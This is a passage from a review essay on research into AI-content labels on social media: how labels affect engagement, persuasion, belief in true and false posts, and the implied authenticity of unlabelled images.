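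One was the photographer Matt Suess, whose case Lee recounts in the *Deccan Herald*. Suess had photographed a sunrise in Canyonlands National Park, blended several frames, and removed a dust spot with Photoshop's generative fill. The automated system marked the result "Made with AI". Suess thought this would make an ordinary viewer think "the whole thing was a prompt". His fear was reasonable, because readers of AI-labelled headlines also tend to assume full automation.

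Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which no longer implies that the photographer generated the whole picture. But as Gamage and colleagues note, it doesn't specify whether AI created the content or only edited it. The rule for applying the label was as much a problem as the wording, because any phrase that covers both removing a dust spot and generating a sunrise will be wrong or uninformative for one of them.

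An alternative is to use different labels for different degrees of AI use. *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* tested "human-created", "AI-enhanced" and "AI-generated" on Instagram profiles in two experiments, with 325 and 371 people. Both AI labels reduced engagement compared with "human-created", as Sørensen reports in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, an article from Copenhagen Business School. The drop was larger for posts that appealed to emotion. "AI-enhanced" did better than "AI-generated", according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, so viewers seem to distinguish the two. But some of the gap between the AI labels and "human-created" may exist because the "human-created" label, which ordinary posts do not carry, itself raised engagement.

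Viewers also have their own ideas about why a post is labelled. In focus groups with 14 people, Jung, Hua and colleagues (2025, *AI-Generated or AI-Modified?*) found that some assumed AI-labelled posts were trendy, some that they were advertisements, and some that they were fake. These readings depended partly on how people thought social media algorithms worked. A group this small can show that such readings exist, but not how common they are. Participants preferred that creators, rather than the platform, label their posts.

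### Crediting in place of warning

*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) extends self-labelling with a prototype that treats disclosure as a credit. Creators state which AI techniques they used and why, attach source images, and mark the altered regions. Viewers can open this record and see how often the creator has disclosed AI use before. An automatic detector checks for undeclared AI use.

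Fifteen viewers examined nine posts about the conflict between the US and Iran, some with AI-generated or AI-edited images and some with originals. After each post, they rated their comfort with the disclosure and their trust in the image's authenticity. In 26 of the 135 pairs of ratings, a viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but distrusted the image. An AI-generated picture of a world leader, which its creator had disclosed as AI-generated, averaged 3.53 out of 5 for comfort and 1.73 for trust. This response seems sensible, because honest disclosure is a reason to think better of the creator but doesn't make an invented scene authentic.

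The accuracy of the credits depended on what creators entered. LeeYouk and Karahalios asked another 15 people, all creators, to describe the same fully generated picture of an airstrike. Nine called it scene simulation, two scene extension and two visual enhancement, and one chose audio cleanup, although the picture was a still image. Nine of the 15 also attached a source image to a different picture that came without one. Participants were describing images they had not made, which probably increased the errors. Even so, a detailed credit may look more reliable than a plain "AI-generated" label but contain more mistakes.

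The study had no group with ordinary AI labels, so it can't show that crediting works better than warning. Eleven of the 15 creators thought the effort of disclosing added credibility, but eight said detailed disclosure could discourage them from using AI.

### Readers who believe the label and are still persuaded

A clear label may not change people's opinions, even when they notice and believe it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a short text by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people were told that an expert AI model had written the text, some were told that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

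The texts raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label made almost no difference compared with no label. The margin of error rules out the label reducing the texts' effect by more than about 1.7 points, which is less than a fifth of it. Inattention can't explain why the label made so little difference, because 94.6% of those given it believed it. Older readers, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

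The conditions favoured this result in some ways. The label described the AI as an expert, which may have offset any distrust, and the texts relied on evidence and reasoning, which readers can assess without knowing the author. Much of a photograph's value as evidence, however, depends on a camera having been at the scene, so AI labels might matter more for pictures than for arguments.

In a British experiment, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with a line stating that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It did not measurably change support for the policy or general concern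 about online misinformation. The team drew its sample at random from postal addresses, so the results represent the national population better than most in this field, which rely on volunteers from online panels.

The loss was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. Based on the reported averages, the drop was about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made AI seem more normal. They ran the survey in mid-2024, when about half of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI. If unfamiliarity was part of the cause, the same label may reduce trust less now. However, the wording named ChatGPT, so some of the effect may reflect opinions of that product.

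### What people do on TikTok

People in most of these experiments said what they would do, which may not match what they actually do. In *Made with AI* (2024), Carney, Riveros and Tully examined real engagement on TikTok before and after the platform made disclosure of AI-generated content mandatory. They analysed about a million posts, according to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*. Posts with a disclosure got 7% to 8% fewer likes and about 7% less overall engagement than similar posts without one, according to Sherlock Communications' summary of the version in the *Journal of Consumer Research*.

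The surveys that found no change in engagement from AI labels could easily have missed an effect of this size. In the ten-label experiment, people who saw no label rated their likelihood of liking a post at about 1.7 on average, on a scale that starts at 1. A 7% cut in the 0.7 points above the bottom of the scale would be about 0.05 points, or roughly 0.05 SD. The two American experiments estimated falls in liking of 0.02 and 0.03 SD, with margins of error of up to 0.14 SD. A loss of this size can still matter to someone who earns a living from views.

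TikTok creators choose whether to use AI, so posts with and without the disclosure may differ in ways the analysis could not fully account for. The team's experiments reduce this concern because they also found lower engagement. *Made with AI* attributes the drop to followers assuming that the creator made less effort, which weakens their parasocial connection, the one-sided bond they feel with the creator. Participants in the misinformation surveys did not follow the people whose posts they saw, so they had little connection with them that a label could weaken.

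The wording of the disclosure mattered for this reason too. When it mentioned Photoshop's neural filters, a set of AI editing tools, participants thought the creator had worked harder than when it simply mentioned AI, and the loss of connection disappeared. Sherlock Communications takes this as a reason to make the human work visible. The finding also gives creators an incentive to choose whichever true description suggests the most work, even if viewers then don't realise AI was involved.

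## How labels affect true content and content without a label

Wittenberg and colleagues tested labels only on misleading images. Real feeds also contain true posts with AI labels and many posts with no label. An AI label can make viewers less likely to believe a true post, and the lack of a label can lead them to believe a false one. Labelling more AI content therefore puts more true posts at risk of being doubted, but it leaves fewer AI fakes unlabelled.

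### True claims that carry an AI label

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people. In the first, Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true, laid out like Facebook posts. Each person saw half the headlines in their original wording and half in a version that ChatGPT wrote from the full article. The experiment varied truth, authorship and label separately.

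Without labels, participants rated the ChatGPT versions of headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals on a six-point scale. An AI label lowered the ChatGPT versions' ratings by 0.21 points, roughly cancelling that advantage, and the drop was about the same for true and false headlines. Participants also rated headlines written by people as less accurate when they were mislabeled as AI-generated.

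A "False" label cut ratings of false headlines by 0.56 points, more than three times the effect of the AI label. Readers evidently don't treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false". But the AI label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, so it didn't help readers tell them apart.

The second experiment tested why the label lowered ratings. Some participants first read a definition of "AI-generated". The label had no detectable effect on those who read that a journalist wrote the article and AI only polished the text, or that AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources. Among those who read that AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article, ratings fell by 0.08 points, close to the 0.10-point fall among participants who read no definition. Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers assume full automation unless told otherwise. A milder definition could keep the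 label from lowering ratings of true articles, but a publisher can honestly use one only if people did most of the work.

An AI label doesn't always reduce trust, even when AI wrote the entire text. Altay and Gilardi describe an experiment by Toff and Simon in which listing the AI's sources greatly reduced the loss of trust. Gallegos and colleagues found that their "expert AI" label did not significantly affect how accurate people judged policy messages to be.

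A label on a picture can also affect belief in the news beside it. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of AI-generated images, as intended, but also lowered belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

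In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern among 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Each person judged 24 posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image. One post used an AI-generated image to illustrate the true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday*. A rough calculation from the paper's odds ratios suggests that labels cut belief in true claims with AI-generated images from about 45% to 40%.

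An AI label on the Lady Gaga picture is no evidence against the casting news, unlike the same label on the picture of Donald Trump's arrest. But the experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the team couldn't find enough true posts with AI images and wrote true captions for images from false posts instead.

### The label that helped false health posts

In all these experiments, an AI label either lowered belief or left it unchanged. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, found a different result. They showed 433 people in China eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, styled after the social network Weibo. GPT-4 had written all eight. Four were accurate, and four were based on rumours that scientists had debunked. Some posts, chosen at random, had a red line of text at the top saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

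The label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. It raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.71 points, according to the coefficients of the paper's statistical model. People rated accurate posts about 0.84 points above false ones when the posts had no label. They could no longer tell the two apart when the posts were labeled, and rated the false ones 0.09 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

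Lin and Zhang suggest that Chinese readers see AI as objective, which helps false posts that sound factual, but also as cold, which hurts the explanations in accurate posts. They didn't test either part of this explanation. Optimism about AI alone can't explain the result, because it should have helped the accurate posts too.

A simpler explanation is that people stopped judging the text and gave anything written by AI much the same rating. If that rating is high, as it might be where people think well of AI, the label makes false posts much more believable and accurate ones slightly less so. If it is low, the label makes both less believable, as in the American and British experiments. Attitudes to AI in the Chinese sample fit this explanation only in part. For the food posts, the label raised belief in false claims by about 1.4 points among people with relatively favourable views of AI,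 but even among those with unfavourable views it still raised belief by 0.7 points.

The subject may matter as much as the country, since readers may expect a machine to provide information about food safety but not an eyewitness account of a protest. No experiment reviewed here compared the same posts in both settings. A gain of 0.71 points is also very large for a one-line label and comes from four false posts, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to set policy.

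### What a missing label suggests

The second side effect, known from research on fact-checking, is that labeling some content can make people believe unlabeled content more. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) attached warnings to some false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings lowered belief in those headlines by 0.032 and raised belief in headlines without warnings by 0.011, about a third as much.

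Readers can't tell whether a headline without a warning has passed a check or never had one. David Rand, one of the study's authors, calls the resulting inference "actually perfectly rational", according to MIT News. The same reasoning applies to AI labels. Suppose that real photographs make up a share r of a feed and AI images a share a, and that the platform labels a share c of the AI images. Then:

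share of unlabelled images that are real = r / (r + a(1 − c))

If half the images in a feed are real and the platform labels half of the AI-generated ones, 67% of the unlabelled images are real (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25)), compared with 50% of the whole feed. Viewers are therefore right, on average, to trust unlabelled images more, but this also lends credibility to the fakes that the platform missed. When AI labels make unlabelled images seem more authentic, researchers call it the implied authenticity effect.

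### The German Instagram experiment

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), tested this with 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Everyone saw twelve posts, mostly about politics, in random order. Six contained real photographs from news outlets, and six contained AI-generated or AI-altered images that had circulated on social media, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring.

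A third of the participants saw no labels. For the others, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, carried a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". After each post, participants rated whether the event shown had taken place, and the team rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 1.

| Images | Change in perceived authenticity |
|---|---|
| Labelled "AI-generated" | −0.091 |
| Labelled "Misleading" | −0.093 |
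| All unlabelled images | +0.019 |
| Unlabelled real photographs | +0.024 |
| Unlabelled AI images | +0.011 (could be due to chance) |

The two labels worked equally well, with effects of about 0.27 SD each, while the gain for unlabelled images was about 0.06 SD. The comparison between the labels is weak evidence about the effect of wording, because the text under "Misleading" also said that AI had generated the media.

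The gain for real photographs made people's judgements more accurate, since those events had happened. Only the gain for unlabelled AI images would be harmful, and it was within the margin of error. The difference between the two gains was also within the margin of error, so the experiment couldn't establish that real photographs gained more than AI images.

Participants were fairly good at spotting the fakes without labels. Across the six pictures of each kind, belief averaged about 0.63 for unlabelled real photographs and about 0.27 for unlabelled AI images. The labels had most effect on the more believable fakes. Belief in the Tyson image fell from 0.39 to about 0.25, while belief in an image of British police with imams, already low at 0.11, fell to about 0.08. The average may therefore understate a label's effect on a very convincing fake.

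The participants were young, with an average age of 31, and unusually skilled with the internet. Such people may need labels less than most, though the team found no clear sign that the effects varied with age or skill.

### How many AI images a platform must label

Pawelczyk and colleagues recommend labelling as much AI content as possible, because every missed image could benefit from the labels on others. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much is enough. If a platform labels a share c of its AI images, the average change in their perceived authenticity is:

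average change = −0.091c + 0.011(1 − c)

When half of the AI images are labelled, average belief in them falls by 0.040. When a fifth are labelled, it falls by 0.009, and when a twentieth are labelled, it rises by 0.006. Average belief stays the same when about 11% are labelled (0.011 / 0.102). If belief in unlabelled AI images instead rises by 0.019, the average for all unlabelled images, this share is about 17%.

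This is only an illustration, because the team measured the spillover with exactly half of the AI images labelled. If a platform labelled only 11%, a missing label would be much weaker evidence that an image is real. In a feed that is half AI, 53% of unlabelled images would be real, barely above the 50% for the whole feed. The spillover would probably shrink too, putting the break-even point below 11%.

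Which images get labeled could matter more. The researchers chose them at random, but on a platform that relies on creators to disclose AI use, only honest creators would add labels. Labels would then reduce belief in harmless images and might slightly increase belief in the fakes that most need a label. An average across all AI images would not show this difference.

### Real photographs with false captions

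Labelling more AI content can't solve every problem with unlabelled content, because misleading posts can be made without AI. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' 24-post experiment included false claims illustrated with human-made photographs, such as a claim that someone had seen an unknown species in Chernobyl. Participants believed these claims more when AI labels appeared elsewhere in the feed. By the same rough calculation from the odds ratios, belief rose by about 3 percentage points, from 28% to 31%. Belief in false claims with AI images fell by about as much.

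Before the survey, the team set out three ways labels might work. They might make people check every post more carefully, make them check only the labelled posts, or serve as a shortcut, with people taking a label to mean "false" and no label to mean "true". The results fitted the shortcut best, although true claims with human-made photographs showed no detectable gain.

Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The team measured this with a standard index of sensitivity:

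d′ = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, and a d′ of zero means that someone believes true and false claims equally often. The average d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.046). In real feeds, the overall effect of labels would depend on the mix of posts. The experiment weighted the four kinds of post equally, but true claims with realistic AI images are probably still rare in news.

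One group saw labels on all the AI images and no others, while another saw a third of the images mislabelled. Belief in false claims shown with human-made photographs did not differ detectably between the two groups. People in the group with perfect labels could correctly infer that an unlabelled photograph was human-made, but they mistakenly treated this as support for the caption. Labelling more AI images wouldn't correct that mistake.

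### Whether labels make people distrust everything

These experiments mostly found that AI labels made unlabelled content seem more authentic, contrary to the common fear that labels would make people suspicious of everything, including real photographs. Unlabelled real photographs seemed more authentic to people in Germany, and partial labelling had the same effect on unlabelled content in the experiments with 11,044 people. Altay and Gilardi found no change in trust in news or journalists after people had seen labelled headlines.

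Altay and Gilardi also found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines, but their results don't rule out a small gain. In their second experiment, they estimated a rise of 0.04 points on the six-point scale, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.11. On a scale from 0 to 1, the upper limit is 0.022, just above the German result of 0.019.

Labels may still cause some distrust that these averages don't show. In *It Works When It Works*, Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025) found that earlier labels had almost no overall effect on whether people thought unlabelled AI images were human-made. They attribute this to two opposing effects, with missing labels making the images seem more authentic and exposure to labelled images making people more sceptical. Estimating each effect separately requires stronger assumptions than estimating the total, so the total is the safer finding.

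General warnings, which don't identify which items to doubt, are more likely to spread distrust than labels on particular items. Altay and Gilardi cite experiments by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow in which people who learned about deepfakes became more likely to think that any video was fake, including real ones. Many people are suspicious without any label, like the British readers who took a real news photograph for AI. Each of the label experiments lasted only one session, so none can show how years of seeing AI labels would affect trust.

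### A positive mark for genuine items

In their second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing, and found a remedy for the implied truth effect. When some true headlines carried a "Verified" tag, the advantage of unmarked headlines disappeared and reversed slightly. With both warnings and "Verified" tags in use, people could tell that nobody had checked a headline that had neither.

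Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label in the same way, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues point to YouTube's "Captured with a camera" notice, which relies on C2PA records. If a share m of real photographs carries such a mark, the earlier formula becomes:

share of unmarked images that are real = r(1 − m) / (r(1 − m) + a(1 − c))

This equals r when m equals c, so a missing mark gives viewers no information. But if a platform labels half of its AI images, marking 5% of its real photographs lowers the share of unmarked images that are real only from 67% to 66%. To remove much of the effect, positive marks would therefore have to be common and viewers would have to notice them.

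Even a common mark would do only part of what "Verified" did, because a Content Credential confirms the picture's origin, whereas "Verified" confirmed the claim itself. A common mark could help viewers who wonder whether an unmarked image is AI-generated, but it could also strengthen the mistake that Höltervennhoff and colleagues found. An intact record apparently did so for the false caption on Feng and colleagues' meteor photograph.

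The slight reversal in the second experiment suggests another risk. If viewers come to expect a mark on genuine photographs, they may start to doubt those without one, including pictures from older cameras and pictures that lost their records when someone took a screenshot.
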